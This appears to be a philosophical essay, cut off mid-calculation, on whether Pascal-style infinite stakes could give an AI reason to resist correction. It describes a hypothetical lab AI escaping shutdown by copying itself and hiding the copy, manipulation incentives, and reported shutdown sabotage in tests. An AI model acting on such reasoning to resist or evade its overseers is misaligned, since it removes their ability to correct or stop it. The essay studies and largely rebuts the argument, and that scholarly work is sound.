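# Do Infinite Stakes For and Against an AI Resisting Correction Cancel Out?

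## The infinite wager for resisting correction

An infinite wager is an argument for doing something because it has a chance, however small, of bringing about an infinite good. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, made the best-known one, for belief in God. Much the same reasoning seems to apply to an AI system that its human overseers want to stop, retrain or shut down. If resisting them might lead to infinite good, the AI has a reason to resist that no finite loss outweighs. Critics of Pascal reply that infinite losses are possible too, so the wager doesn't show which choice is better.

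Take an AI that manages a research laboratory. Its overseers, the people entitled to correct it, have found a fault and plan to shut it down this evening. The AI can let them, or it can copy itself to a server they do not control. It rates the shutdown as almost certainly sensible. But it also gives a credence of one in a billion to the hypothesis that its own continued operation would lead to infinite good, say through a discovery that makes room for endlessly many happy lives. (Credence is how probable an agent takes a hypothesis to be, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

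The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its credence. Suppose the good is worth a trillion units, and escaping is certain to do 1,000 units of harm through broken trust and an unrepaired fault. At a credence of a billionth, the expected good is also 1,000 units, so escaping and allowing the shutdown have equal expected value. An AI with half that credence should let the shutdown go ahead. If the good is instead infinite, a billionth of it is still infinite, and so is a billionth of a billionth. Subtracting 1,000 units, or the value of every life on Earth, still leaves an infinite expected value.

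Correcting an AI includes stopping it, retraining it and shutting it down. An AI resists correction if it prevents any of these, and accepts correction if it lets them happen. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite default incentives not to. At a minimum, it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and remains correctable even as it builds new systems. The laboratory AI fails the first requirement if it escapes, and also fails the second if it hides the copy.

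### Pascal's matrix and the AI's

Pascal left his argument in unfinished notes, and modern readers reconstruct it as a decision problem with two acts and two possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* gives the standard version, in which p is the credence that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers:

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
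|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Infinity plus any finite number is infinity, and so is infinity times any positive number. The expected value of wagering for God is therefore p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞ for any positive p, while that of wagering against is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. Only a credence of exactly zero blocks this result, since by the usual convention zero times infinity is zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, call this the swamping effect of infinity, and because of it the wager applies to anyone with a positive credence, however small.

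Carrying the matrix over to the AI, a step that neither of these works takes, needs little more than new labels:

| | Continued operation leads to infinite good (p) | It does not (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Resist correction | ∞ | g₁ |
| Accept correction | g₂ | g₃ |

Here g₁ can be arbitrarily low, as long as it is finite. It could represent a faulty AI escaping and wrecking a city. Pascal also gave a simpler argument, without probabilities, that the worst result of wagering for God is at least as good as the best result of wagering against. An AI cannot use this argument, because resisting a justified shutdown plainly does harm if the hypothesis is false, so it needs the version with expected values.

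### What the wager assumes

Spelled out for an AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An infinite good is possible.
2. The AI should give that possibility a positive credence.
3. Resisting correction makes the good likelier than accepting it does.
4. The AI should choose the act with the higher expected value.

An AI's choice could have infinite stakes in at least two ways. One is through new technology. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) describes a future in which our descendants discover new physics that lets them create infinitely many people in a cosmos that would otherwise have been finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023) mentions infinite simulations, "baby universes" and computers that finish infinitely many steps in finite time, and treats such scenarios as improbable but not impossible. The other way needs no new technology, because the universe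 may already hold infinitely many people very like you, facing choices very like yours. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, so in such a universe it treats your one donation to charity as saving infinitely many lives, as *On infinite ethics* points out. An AI that reasoned the same way could take its own resistance as evidence that infinitely many similar AIs resist.

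The wager affects only an AI that places infinite value on something. Bostrom observes that a person can answer Pascal by not having an infinitely strong preference for heaven. Someone whose ethics adds up value across the whole world can't give this answer, because infinitely many good lives, each worth at least some fixed positive amount, add up to infinite value. If the same holds for AIs, the wager is a much greater threat to an AI built to maximize total welfare than to one that runs a warehouse and earns a capped score.

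On the second premise, Bostrom thinks any coherent and imaginable scenario should presumably get some positive probability. *On infinite ethics* gives a reason: an agent with zero credence in a hypothesis has ruled out ever getting evidence for it. Updating on evidence multiplies the old credence by some factor, so a credence of zero stays at zero. Hájek and Jackson discuss the general principle, which philosophers call regularity, that only impossibilities deserve credence zero. The principle has known exceptions. For example, a radium atom might decay at any of uncountably many instants, and standard probability theory gives each exact instant probability zero, though the atom may well decay at one of them. An agent with no evidence on a question might also have no credence in it at all, not even zero, which leaves no number to multiply infinity by. These are reasonable ways to reject the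 premise, but designers would be rash to rely on them, since an AI that does useful science has to keep an open mind about strange physics.

Pascal's matrix almost guarantees the third premise, because it gives the infinite reward only to those who wager for God. The AI's matrix copies that feature by making g₂ finite, but this is doubtful, because shutting down one system does not stop other systems, or people, from reaching the same infinite good later. If accepting correction leaves even a tiny chance of that good, then accepting also has infinite expected value, and the two options tie under the arithmetic above. To break the tie, the wager needs a rule on which a larger chance of an infinite good beats a smaller one. Such a rule is intuitively appealing. Hájek and Jackson cite a choice between a 0.9 chance and a 0.1 chance of infinite utility, where anyone would take the first. But Bostrom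 finds that one such rule would require an act that raised the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 per cent, with no offsetting effect on the probability of infinite bad, even if the act were certain to destroy a million human species.

The remaining premise is about expected value, and the classical theory of expected value does not allow infinite values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave one of its standard formulations, assumed continuity, which means that if an agent prefers C to B and B to A, then some gamble between C and A is exactly as good for that agent as B. Let A be nothing, B one dollar and C heaven. For someone who values heaven infinitely, a gamble with any chance of heaven is better than the dollar and a gamble with no chance of heaven is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. Soares and colleagues define the rational agents they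 worry about as von Neumann–Morgenstern agents, so an AI that fully met their definition could not face the infinite wager.

This gives little relief, though, because a large enough finite prize works as well as an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson note that a finite audience has a smallest positive credence among its members, and the prize only has to be large enough to outweigh that. In the laboratory case, any prize above a trillion units is enough. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies this finite version, Pascal's mugging, to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In its example, an AGI wants as many paperclips as possible, and someone threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. A credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat is enough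 to make it comply. The paper adds that the AGI might want to rewrite its own utility function (the scoring of outcomes that it maximizes) to become immune to such threats.

### The argument on LessWrong

*AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a blunt version of the AI wager. It starts from the claim that an outcome with infinite utility must dominate an agent's behaviour, however small its probability. It then uses two results from logic, Fitch's paradox of knowability and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to argue that some truths may be unknowable. The post concludes that nobody can rule out the existence of an infinitely valuable outcome, so its probability is above zero, and that any AGI that works this out will seek power, whatever goal its designers gave it.

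The logic adds very little support, because being impossible to disprove doesn't give a statement any particular probability. One commenter objected that "outcome with infinite utility" might be meaningless and so have no probability at all. The third premise has a worse gap. Even if some possible outcome is infinitely good, that alone doesn't show which act leads to it, and the post gives no argument that power does.

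Another commenter tried to fill the gap. The commenter called infinite value an assumption, comparing it to presuming that one can divide by zero, but described an AI for which something like the conclusion would hold. This AI believes that many states of extremely high value are possible, does not yet know what they are worth, and plans with them in mind. Power helps it reach such states whichever they turn out to be, so its planning converges on seeking power. But the argument requires that the AI's prior, the spread of credence it has before seeing the evidence, allow for unknown positive values and not lean heavily towards negative ones. An AI that expected unexplored states to be mostly terrible would have good reason to avoid them, and perhaps to welcome someone who could switch it off. The post's author replied that scientists take an infinite universe seriously, which defends the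 possibility of infinite value but does not address the condition on the prior.

A commenter imagined an act with a 99 per cent chance of infinite positive utility and a 0.001 per cent chance of infinite negative utility, and suggested that its expected utility is undefined because infinity minus infinity is undefined in standard mathematics. The author replied that a breakdown in the mathematics does not make an infinite outcome impossible. That is true, but an undefined expected value gives no reason to choose any act, so it cannot support the post's argument for seeking power.

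### Ordinary reasons to avoid shutdown

The more familiar argument that AIs will resist correction doesn't depend on infinite stakes. An AI with almost any goal will get more of what it wants if it keeps running and keeps that goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that only wants to fill the world with titanium cubes. It has no special attachment to itself, but the world will end up with more cubes if it contains an agent devoted to them, so the AI will want to stay that agent. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that an agent can meet a few harmless-looking conditions and still, in many cases, try to control whether its shutdown button is pressed. It may prevent people from pressing the button or get them to press it, even when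 this means giving up something else it wants.

Soares and colleagues use a small model to show when an AI gains by manipulating its programmers. The programmers give the AI a payoff for shutting down when they press a button. The AI can sacrifice some value to take a manipulative action that lowers the probability of the press by δ. It gains by doing so when δ × (value of running − shutdown payoff) exceeds the expected sacrifice. If the shutdown payoff is too low, the AI has an incentive to stop the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is too high, to get them to press it. In the simplest version of the model, the programmers can remove both incentives by setting the payoff equal to the most the AI could get with the button unpressed. Soares and colleagues do not make the value of running infinite, but if it were, the AI would gain by manipulating for every δ above zero and every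 finite sacrifice, and no finite shutdown payoff would remove its incentive to prevent the press.

Some formal models rule out the infinite wager because their assumptions keep total value finite. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing has strictly higher value. This agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, in which each later step counts for less, and each reward is capped. If the cap is 1 and each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the whole infinite future is worth at most 100. Such an agent can still have a strong reason to resist, but a large enough finite loss would outweigh it.

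People dispute whether existing models show even the ordinary incentive. Under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one commenter argued that models in Palisade Research's tests appeared to sabotage a shutdown because they were confused about their instructions. A member of Palisade replied that some models subverted shutdown even after explicit instructions about which order took priority. Neither claim is evidence about the infinite wager. An AI acting on that wager would keep resisting as the downsides of resistance grew and its credence in the good fell, whereas an AI with only finite reasons would eventually stop.

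The wager's four premises leave out any infinite loss from resisting, which the commenter's condition on the prior brings in. A counter-hypothesis is a hypothesis on which resisting correction brings infinite loss or accepting it brings infinite gain. The many-gods objection to Pascal appeals to similar rivals, gods who reward other choices. Are there counter-hypotheses for an AI that faces correction? If so, do they deserve as much credence as the hypothesis that favours resisting? And if the two credences are very close but not equal, does the small difference restore the wager at full strength, in favour of whichever side has more credence?

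## The many-gods objection and its strong and weak versions

The many-gods objection began as a one-line remark by Denis Diderot, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Paul Saka explains that Diderot meant decision theory gives no basis for choosing among the world's religions. Pascal's matrix has one column for God, and that God rewards Pascal's kind of belief. If we add a column for a Muslim God who gives Muslims an infinite reward, then becoming a Muslim also has infinite expected value.

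Adding a rival god to Pascal's wager does not by itself justify unbelief. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan considers a matrix with a god who saves only Christians, a god who saves only Muslims, and no god at all. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, but unbelief still has finite value, so the unbeliever is still making a mistake. Duncan then considers a god who saves everybody, which gives unbelief infinite expected value as well. Pascal's defender can answer that unbelievers are saved only if this god exists, whereas Christians are also saved if the god who favours them exists.

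So the critics needed a god who prefers unbelievers. Duncan, following the philosopher Jeff Jordan, traces the first use of such a god against Pascal to Leslie Stephen in 1898. More than a century earlier, David Hume had remarked, though not about the wager, that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would have a claim to his indulgence. Saka describes a modern form, the "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying sceptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who come to believe out of self-interest. Martin's *Pascal's Wager as an Argument for Not Believing in God* (1983) uses decision theory to turn the wager into an argument for atheism.

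*Pascal's Wager: a Reason to Hesitate* (Wollen, 2022) cites a 1994 paper by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober for the idea of a godless universe in which atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell. Without a god, something like a law of nature would have to give the atheists their eternal pleasure. The idea is far-fetched, but it shows that a rival prospect needs only a reliable connection between an act and an infinite result.

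### Four hypotheses about correction

An AI facing correction is in much the same position. None of these writers discusses that case, but the objection carries over once the AI's matrix has columns for the prospects that the wager leaves out. There are four basic hypotheses, illustrated here with the laboratory AI, whose overseers might also retrain it instead of shutting it down:

| Hypothesis | Credence | How it might come true | Favours |
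|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting brings infinite gain | r+ | The AI escapes and finishes research that makes room for endlessly many happy lives. Its overseers would have dropped the research. | Resisting |
| Resisting brings infinite loss | r− | The AI escapes with its fault unrepaired and builds a self-sustaining computer full of minds that suffer for ever. Nobody can switch it off. | Accepting |
| Accepting brings infinite gain | a+ | The overseers learn from the fault and build a sound successor, which makes the discovery. An escaped AI would have wiped out the people who do this work. | Accepting |
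| Accepting brings infinite loss | a− | Retraining goes wrong and leaves the AI with the goal of causing suffering, which it then pursues for ever. | Resisting |

Under each hypothesis, the option it doesn't mention has a finite result. The AI can have positive credence in all four hypotheses, and the rest of its credence goes to the possibility that nothing infinite is at stake. The original wager is the special case in which r+ is positive and the other three credences are zero.

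An irreversible catastrophe can be a finite loss. If an escaped AI killed everyone on a planet whose future would have been finite, the loss would be terrible but finite. The loss is infinite if the catastrophe never ends, as in the story for r−. It is also infinite, in a sense, if the catastrophe destroys a future that would have been infinitely good. The table counts that case under a+, because accepting correction would have brought the infinite good.

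Not every rival prospect helps the overseers. If the AI realises that escaping to a second server might lead to infinite good just as well as escaping to the first, then, as with Diderot's imam, it no longer knows where to go but still has an infinite reason to leave. The chance that someone else makes the discovery whatever the AI does is like the god who saves everybody. It is the same whether or not the AI resists, and resisting adds the further chance r+. To oppose the wager, the overseers need r− or a+.

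### Any positive credence

Duncan calls the objection "ambitious" when its supporters hold that any positive probability for r− or a+ is enough. They argue that a god who favours sceptics isn't a contradiction, so by the principle of regularity unbelief has a positive chance of an infinite reward. By Pascal's own arithmetic, unbelief then has the same expected value as belief, even if the sceptic's god is only "a mere speck" more likely than impossible.

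Suppose the AI's credence r+ is one in a billion, its credence a+ is one in a billion billion, and its other two credences are zero. Resisting and accepting then both have infinite expected value, so the wager gives the AI no reason to resist, and the overseers don't have to argue that a+ is high.

If overseers rely on the ambitious version, the tie removes the AI's infinite reason to resist correction, but it also removes every ordinary reason to accept it. Saka gives an example that goes back to Antony Duff. You might go to heaven if you brush your teeth, and you might go to heaven if you don't. Infinity plus the benefit of clean teeth equals infinity minus the harm of cavities, so brushing is no better than not brushing. By the same arithmetic, an AI with a little credence in both r+ and a+ should be indifferent between a quiet shutdown and an escape that wrecks a city.

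Duncan thinks the ambitious version fails anyway, and uses two lottery tickets to show why. Someone draws a marble from an urn that holds a million, one white and the rest black. The ticket SAFE BET wins if the marble is black, and LONG SHOT wins if it is white, so their chances of winning are 0.999999 and 0.000001. If the prize is a million dollars, everyone should take SAFE BET. If it is a trillion units of happiness, the case for SAFE BET is even clearer. If it is infinite happiness, SAFE BET still looks far better, but the two tickets tie in expected value.

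Duncan concludes that any method decision theorists adopt to make SAFE BET the better ticket will also make it matter which god is more probable. One such method favours the larger chance of an infinite good. Duncan prefers to replace infinity with an arbitrarily large finite number, which makes SAFE BET worth nearly a million times as much as LONG SHOT. As in Pascal's mugging, a large enough finite payoff can still outweigh every worldly concern.

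A supporter of the ambitious version could reply that the bad arithmetic is Pascal's, so an absurd result counts against him and not his critics. That's fair, but the wager still works if a large finite prize replaces the infinite one and removes the bad arithmetic, while the ambitious objection fails. Once the probabilities matter, a sceptic's god with a trillionth of the Christian god's probability no longer balances it. For the AI, an r+ of one in a billion easily outweighs an a+ of one in a billion billion, provided the two gains are equally large and r− and a− are zero. The overseers therefore have to say something about how likely a rival hypothesis is, not just that it is possible.

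### Too close to call

Duncan's replacement, the "modest" version, grants that the more probable god is the better bet but denies that anyone can tell which god that is.

The New Testament purports to give evidence for a god who saves Christians, while no scripture describes a god who saves sceptics. Duncan considers this evidence extremely weak at best, since the gospels sometimes contradict one another, their writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events, and other religions have their own miracle stories. But with a prize this large, even weak evidence is enough to favour Christianity unless something offsets it.

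Duncan thinks a moral argument offsets this. A perfectly good god would not deny people salvation for beliefs they hold innocently. Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so a god who withholds it does no injustice. Duncan compares this god to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every pupil except one, because she dislikes that child's red hair. None of the pupils deserved candy, but she still wronged the one she left out. If that is right, the idea of a perfectly good god who excludes people over their beliefs may well be contradictory. Duncan isn't certain of this, and so gives each such god some probability, but at most a small fraction of 1 per cent.

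The moral argument also counts against the sceptic's god, since that god excludes people too, but Duncan argues that it counts less. The wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists. Unbelievers in that situation are following the evidence, while believers go beyond it, so a god who rewards respect for evidence is at least rewarding a virtue. Scripture makes the Christian-favouring god slightly more likely, and moral considerations do the same for the sceptic's god, but both probabilities are minute. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh these considerations precisely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001 per cent.

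Yet a difference of 0.001 percentage points would be enough to give Christianity an incomparably higher expected value. In one of Duncan's own examples, the Christian-favouring god has a probability of 0.00002 and the sceptic's god 0.00001. The modest version therefore works only if nobody can detect such a gap.

Duncan's comparison is hard because the evidence conflicts and has no common scale. Nobody knows how many contradictory gospels it takes to match one argument about fairness. Small probabilities alone wouldn't make the comparison hard, since anyone can tell that one chance in a million is larger than one in a trillion, even though they differ by less than 0.001 per cent. Still, some people do reach a judgment. *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, a blog post that answers twenty objections in under a hundred words each, weighs God's apparent hiddenness and our ability to follow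 evidence against the long record of testimony for gods who reward belief, and its author suspects that the testimony is stronger. This is only a hunch, but someone who trusts it has all that the wager requires.

Refusing to say which probability is larger also differs from judging them equal. Duncan recommends refusing and concludes that the wager is indeterminate. A credence given as a range of probabilities might represent this refusal. The modest version does not show that the two infinite prospects cancel.

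Duncan's moral argument does not apply to an AI, at least not directly. It works by showing that a perfectly good god would be unlikely to run heaven in a certain way. The four hypotheses in the table involve faulty software, retraining and physics, and nobody's good character makes any of them less probable. Duncan faces a similar problem with imperfect gods, whose flaws might lead them to exclude people. Duncan answers that the scriptural evidence disappears in that case too, because the Christian scriptures do not describe a flawed god, so neither side has an advantage.

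The laboratory AI does have conflicting evidence of another kind. Its research results may seem to support r+. But its overseers have found a fault that may have distorted its reading of those results. And if the results are sound, a repaired successor could use them too, which supports a+. An AI might reasonably find that it can't compare these considerations on one scale, but it might also find that it can, in which case the modest version would no longer protect the overseers.

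Wollen gives an example of someone who backs the most likely infinite prospect. Lenny grew up in a cult devoted to Lord Dum Dum, a deity who condemns to eternal torment any follower who knowingly thinks critically. Lenny finds the cult absurd but gives it a credence of 3 per cent, which is more than he gives any other religion that promises eternal joy. If he follows the wager, he must convert at once and can never reconsider, because that would require critical thinking. Wollen admits that the example doesn't show where the wager goes wrong. A defender could also say that Lenny undervalues his freedom to change religions later, and to answer this Wollen has to stipulate that Lenny knows very little about other religions. An AI that escapes because it rates r+ slightly above a+ makes a similar commitment, since it puts itself out of reach of the people best placed to tell it that its comparison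 was wrong.

### Which rivals count

Many defenders of Pascal try to keep the sceptic's gods out of the decision matrix so that they don't have to compare probabilities. This is tempting because the rival gods in the literature are often far-fetched. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, lists gods who require us to step on every third crack in the pavement, gods who punish us in proportion to the insects we have killed, and gods who reward only people who like Chardonnay best.

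Jordan, in *Pascal's wager revisited*, offers two ways to exclude them. One is to give probability zero to any "cooked-up" theology that has nothing in its favour beyond being logically possible. Jordan compares this to Jones's certainty that she had parents, since she can reasonably give no credence to the logical possibility that she had none. A clever bookmaker could in principle offer someone with such credences a set of bets that look fair but are sure to lose money. Jordan accepts this, arguing that only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

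The other way is to consider only live hypotheses, meaning those a person could adopt without extensive changes to their other beliefs. For many people, theism is live but Druidism is not. Jordan treats the amount of revision as a disadvantage, which decides between two options that are otherwise about equally well supported. This makes sense as a tie-breaker, but it is a much weaker reason to remove an infinite prospect from the matrix, because the disadvantage of changing one's beliefs is finite, and the wager's reasoning gives finite disadvantages no weight against infinite prospects.

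According to Pasternack, Jordan also appeals to tradition. Generations of inquirers have examined the established religions, but nobody has examined the Chardonnay god in this way. Jordan therefore calls the invented gods "maximally implausible" and leaves them out, much as people ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. Pasternack objects that past inquirers were as clever as we are but knew much less. Isaac Newton was Thomas Aquinas's intellectual equal, yet Newton's law of inertia undermined Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. Traditions also held for centuries that demons cause disease. Surviving that kind of scrutiny makes a hypothesis a little more credible, but hardly enough to justify ignoring all the others.

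Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, attacks the tradition test on epistemological and anthropological grounds, and the encyclopedia article gives several replies to such restrictions. Pascal's defenders have never clearly defined a "genuine option", and if it only means one that doesn't strike a person as bizarre, it is hard to tell apart from prejudice. Diderot makes a similar point in *Thoughts on Religion* when he remarks that childhood education is what stops a Muslim from being baptised and a Christian from being circumcised. Saka also asks why anyone should ignore an improbable option when the stakes are high enough. Pascal's defenders would find this hard to answer, since their own argument depends on unbelievers taking an improbable God seriously.

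Even the traditional religions include rivals to Pascal's God. Saka's example is a form of Buddhism without a god, in which people reach nirvana only by clearing their minds of thoughts, including thoughts about God. This rival passes the tradition test and favours unbelief. Duncan adds that a person who has any evidence for a hypothesis can't give it probability zero just by declaring that it isn't a live option for them.

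Pasternack's own filter uses only what decision theory requires. A hypothesis belongs in the matrix only if everyone who makes the same choice gets the same result when the hypothesis is true. This rules out trickster gods such as the Norse Loki, whose column would have no definite values. Loki might reward one follower and reject another on a whim. An AI could use the test to discard a hypothesis on which resisting brings infinite gain or infinite loss at random, with no fixed odds. All four hypotheses in the table pass the test, since each connects one choice with one result.

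The live-hypothesis test is worrying when applied to AIs, because what an AI can believe without much revision depends on its training, the closest thing it has to Diderot's childhood education. If training has convinced the AI that its own work is uniquely valuable, r+ will fit its other beliefs easily, while r− and a+ may require it to rethink a great deal. The test would then exclude the hypotheses that favor correction, and would do so most reliably in AIs whose beliefs about themselves most need correcting.

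Tradition doesn't help the wager either. People have long told stories about creations that turn on their makers, but telling a story doesn't test whether it is true, and the harm in these stories is usually finite. Physicists can examine whether anyone could create a new universe, but their work doesn't bear on whether an AI that resisted its overseers would create one or fill it with happy lives. Generations of inquirers have tested r+ no more than the other three hypotheses. A strict tradition test would therefore exclude all four and leave the AI with its finite reasons, which in the laboratory favour accepting the shutdown, while a loose test would admit all four. To support the wager for resisting, a test would have to admit r+ and exclude both r− and a+, and neither Jordan's tests nor Pasternack's gives an AI grounds for that.

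## How infinite gains and losses are compared

An AI that keeps all four hypotheses in its matrix still has to weigh them against one another. Suppose the laboratory AI has these credences, in millionths:

| | Infinite gain | Infinite loss |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | r+ = 3 | r− = 2 |
| Accept | a+ = 2 | a− = 1 |

Resisting correction is more likely than accepting it to bring about something infinitely good, but also more likely to bring about something infinitely bad. For simplicity, assume that a finite result means a loss of 1,000 units if the AI resists and no loss if it accepts. The rules for comparing such options come from work on Pascal's wager and on the ethics of infinite worlds. That work does not cover an AI facing correction, so every application to the laboratory below extends it.

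### Infinity minus infinity

Decision theorists usually represent infinite value with the extended real numbers, which are the real numbers plus ∞ and −∞. Bartha (2007) sets out the rules for these numbers in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*. They include the two rules that give Pascal's wager its infinite expected value, but they leave ∞ − ∞ undefined. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* starts from the same rules. Critics of the wager who say that opposite infinite prospects cancel seem to assume that ∞ − ∞ equals zero, which these rules don't allow.

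∞ − ∞ is left undefined for good reason. If it were 0, then (1 + ∞) − ∞ would also be 0, because 1 + ∞ = ∞. But grouping the same terms as 1 + (∞ − ∞) would give 1. Counting leads to the same problem. Removing infinitely many numbers from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves none if all of them are removed, seven if only those above seven are removed, and infinitely many if only the even numbers are removed.

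For the laboratory AI, the expected value of resisting is 0.000003 × ∞ + 0.000002 × (−∞) plus a finite amount, which comes to ∞ − ∞ and is undefined. The expected value of accepting is also ∞ − ∞. The options aren't tied, because neither has a defined value to compare. An instruction to choose the higher expected value therefore gives the AI no guidance, and the AI can't follow it by comparing only the 1,000 units of harm.

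Jackson and Rogers show the same thing with religions in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*. In their example, Christianity, Islam and an undiscovered law of nature that favours atheists would each bring infinite reward to one group and infinite punishment to everyone else. Whichever group you join, your expected value is ∞ + (−∞) + (−∞).

People can still tell which of two gambles between infinite gain and infinite loss is better. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes three coin tosses that bring infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails. One coin is fair, one lands heads nine times in ten, and one lands tails nine times in ten. Anyone would prefer the coin that favours heads and avoid the one that favours tails, yet none of the three gambles has an expected value. If opposite infinities simply cancelled to zero, all three would be worth nothing, and the coin that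 favours heads would be no better than the one that favours tails. The claim that infinite stakes cancel therefore can't rest on arithmetic with ∞ alone and needs a further rule that takes account of the probabilities.

### Mixed strategies

Infinite expected values make options hard to compare even when there are no infinite losses. In the original wager, r+ is the only infinite prospect. Resisting has infinite expected value, but so does tossing a fair coin and resisting only if it lands heads, because half of infinity is infinity. Philosophers call this a mixed strategy, a plan that leaves the choice between two acts to chance. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) develops the point from earlier work by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff. By Pascal's arithmetic, wagering for God only if a die lands on six is as good as wagering outright. So is wagering only if your lottery ticket wins,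 or only if you see a meteor pass through a mountain by a quantum fluke.

Even without a coin or a die, someone who goes for a beer to avoid thinking about God has some chance of ending up a believer. Having a beer therefore also has infinite expected value, and so does worshipping the devil. Hájek concludes that the wager is invalid, because all its premises could be true and it still wouldn't follow that you should wager for God.

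An AI that accepts correction is in the same position as the beer drinker. Suppose it intends to allow the shutdown, but there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a power cut delays the technicians and the AI changes its mind and escapes. A trillionth of 3 in a million is still more than zero, so multiplying it by infinity gives infinity. The AI might also contribute without escaping, if its notes help someone make the discovery a century later. By the wager's arithmetic, accepting correction is therefore as good as resisting it, even for an AI that considers its own escape by far the best hope of infinite good.

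As in Duff's toothbrushing example, though, the tie includes harmful acts as well as harmless ones. Hájek thinks the result discredits this way of using infinite utilities, since practical reasoning is surely of some use. Adding infinite losses makes the problem worse, because if every act has some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss, no act has a defined expected value.

Hájek requires that in a repaired wager, the infinite good still outweighs every finite one, and a smaller chance of it has a smaller expected value. Philosophers have found several ways to meet both requirements, and what the laboratory AI should do can depend on which one it uses.

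### The likeliest route to the prize

In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties between acts with infinite expected value by choosing the one most likely to secure the prize. Under this rule, the AI should resist outright, because resisting gives it 3 chances in a million of infinite good, while tossing a coin to decide gives it 2.5 and accepting correction gives it 2.

Hájek and Jackson point out that this raises a question about what the options are. Perhaps nobody can simply wager for God, but can only try or intend to. Likewise, an AI can only try to escape. Suppose an attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the overseers would abandon the research for good after a failed attempt. Trying to escape then gives a 1.8-in-a-million chance of infinite good, and accepting correction becomes the more likely way to reach it.

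Bartha raises a different objection. For finite prizes, the standard axioms already imply that a better chance of the same prize is preferable. Extending this to infinite prizes is plausible, but it looks ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of preferences.

The bigger problem for the AI is that Schlesinger's rule covers only gains. A mirror-image rule, to choose the act least likely to bring infinite loss, would favour accepting, at 1 in a million against 2. The extended decision rule, which Bostrom presents as a generalization or correction of Schlesinger's, combines the two. For each act A, the AI works out

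P(+ | A) − P(− | A)

where P(+ | A) is the probability, if the AI does A, of a world whose good is infinite and whose bad, if any, is finite. P(− | A) is the probability of the reverse, infinite bad with only finite good. If one act has the largest difference, the AI should choose it. If several acts share the largest difference, the AI should choose among them by their expected value on the assumption that the world is finite. The rule gives infinite value lexical priority over finite value, which means that finite value only breaks ties, much as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

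Resisting scores 3 − 2 = 1 in a million, and accepting scores 2 − 1 = 1 in a million. Both scores favour the good, so neither option's infinite prospects cancel completely. But the scores are equal, so the choice depends on the 1,000 units of finite harm, and the AI should accept correction. If the scores had differed at all, the finite harm would not have counted.

The extended decision rule does not distinguish between larger and smaller infinite goods unless one belongs to a higher order of infinity. Bostrom would handle that case by adding an earlier stage to the procedure. *On infinite ethics* describes a single lizard, barely conscious and slightly happy, floating in space for eternity. The rule gives a chance of this lizard existing the same weight as an equal chance of an endless utopia.

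Bostrom's definitions also exclude any world that contains both infinite good and infinite bad. This omission is serious for the laboratory AI, whose discovery would allow infinitely many lives. If even one life in a billion is miserable, there will be infinitely many miserable lives, and the discovery will add nothing to P(+ | resist). An AI that applied the rule strictly might therefore have to exclude its most realistic prospects of infinite good.

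### Relative utilities

Bartha compares outcomes using ratios instead of assigning infinite values to single outcomes. The relative utility U(A, B; Z) is roughly how much better A is than a base point Z, divided by how much better B is than Z, where Z is no better than either A or B. A has infinite utility relative to B when the agent would give up B for a gamble that gives any chance of A, however small, and Z otherwise. This definition uses only preferences between gambles, so it doesn't depend on the arithmetic of ∞.

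In Pascal's wager, salvation has a utility of 1 relative to itself, and every earthly result has a utility of 0 relative to salvation. The expected relative utility of wagering for God then equals the credence that God exists. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has half that expected relative utility, so the two options no longer tie. Schlesinger's rule follows from this calculation, which answers the complaint that the rule is ad hoc.

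Infinite losses fit in if the base point is the infinite loss itself. The scale then runs from 0 for the infinite loss to 1 for the infinite gain, and the position of an ordinary finite result depends on the AI's preferences. Suppose it treats the gain and the loss as equal and opposite. Offered a gamble between them, it will prefer the gamble to any ordinary result if the gain is the likelier of the two, and prefer the ordinary result if the loss is likelier. Every ordinary result therefore sits at 0.5. The two options come out as follows:

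- Resist: 0.000003 × 1 + 0.000002 × 0 + 0.999995 × 0.5 = 0.5000005
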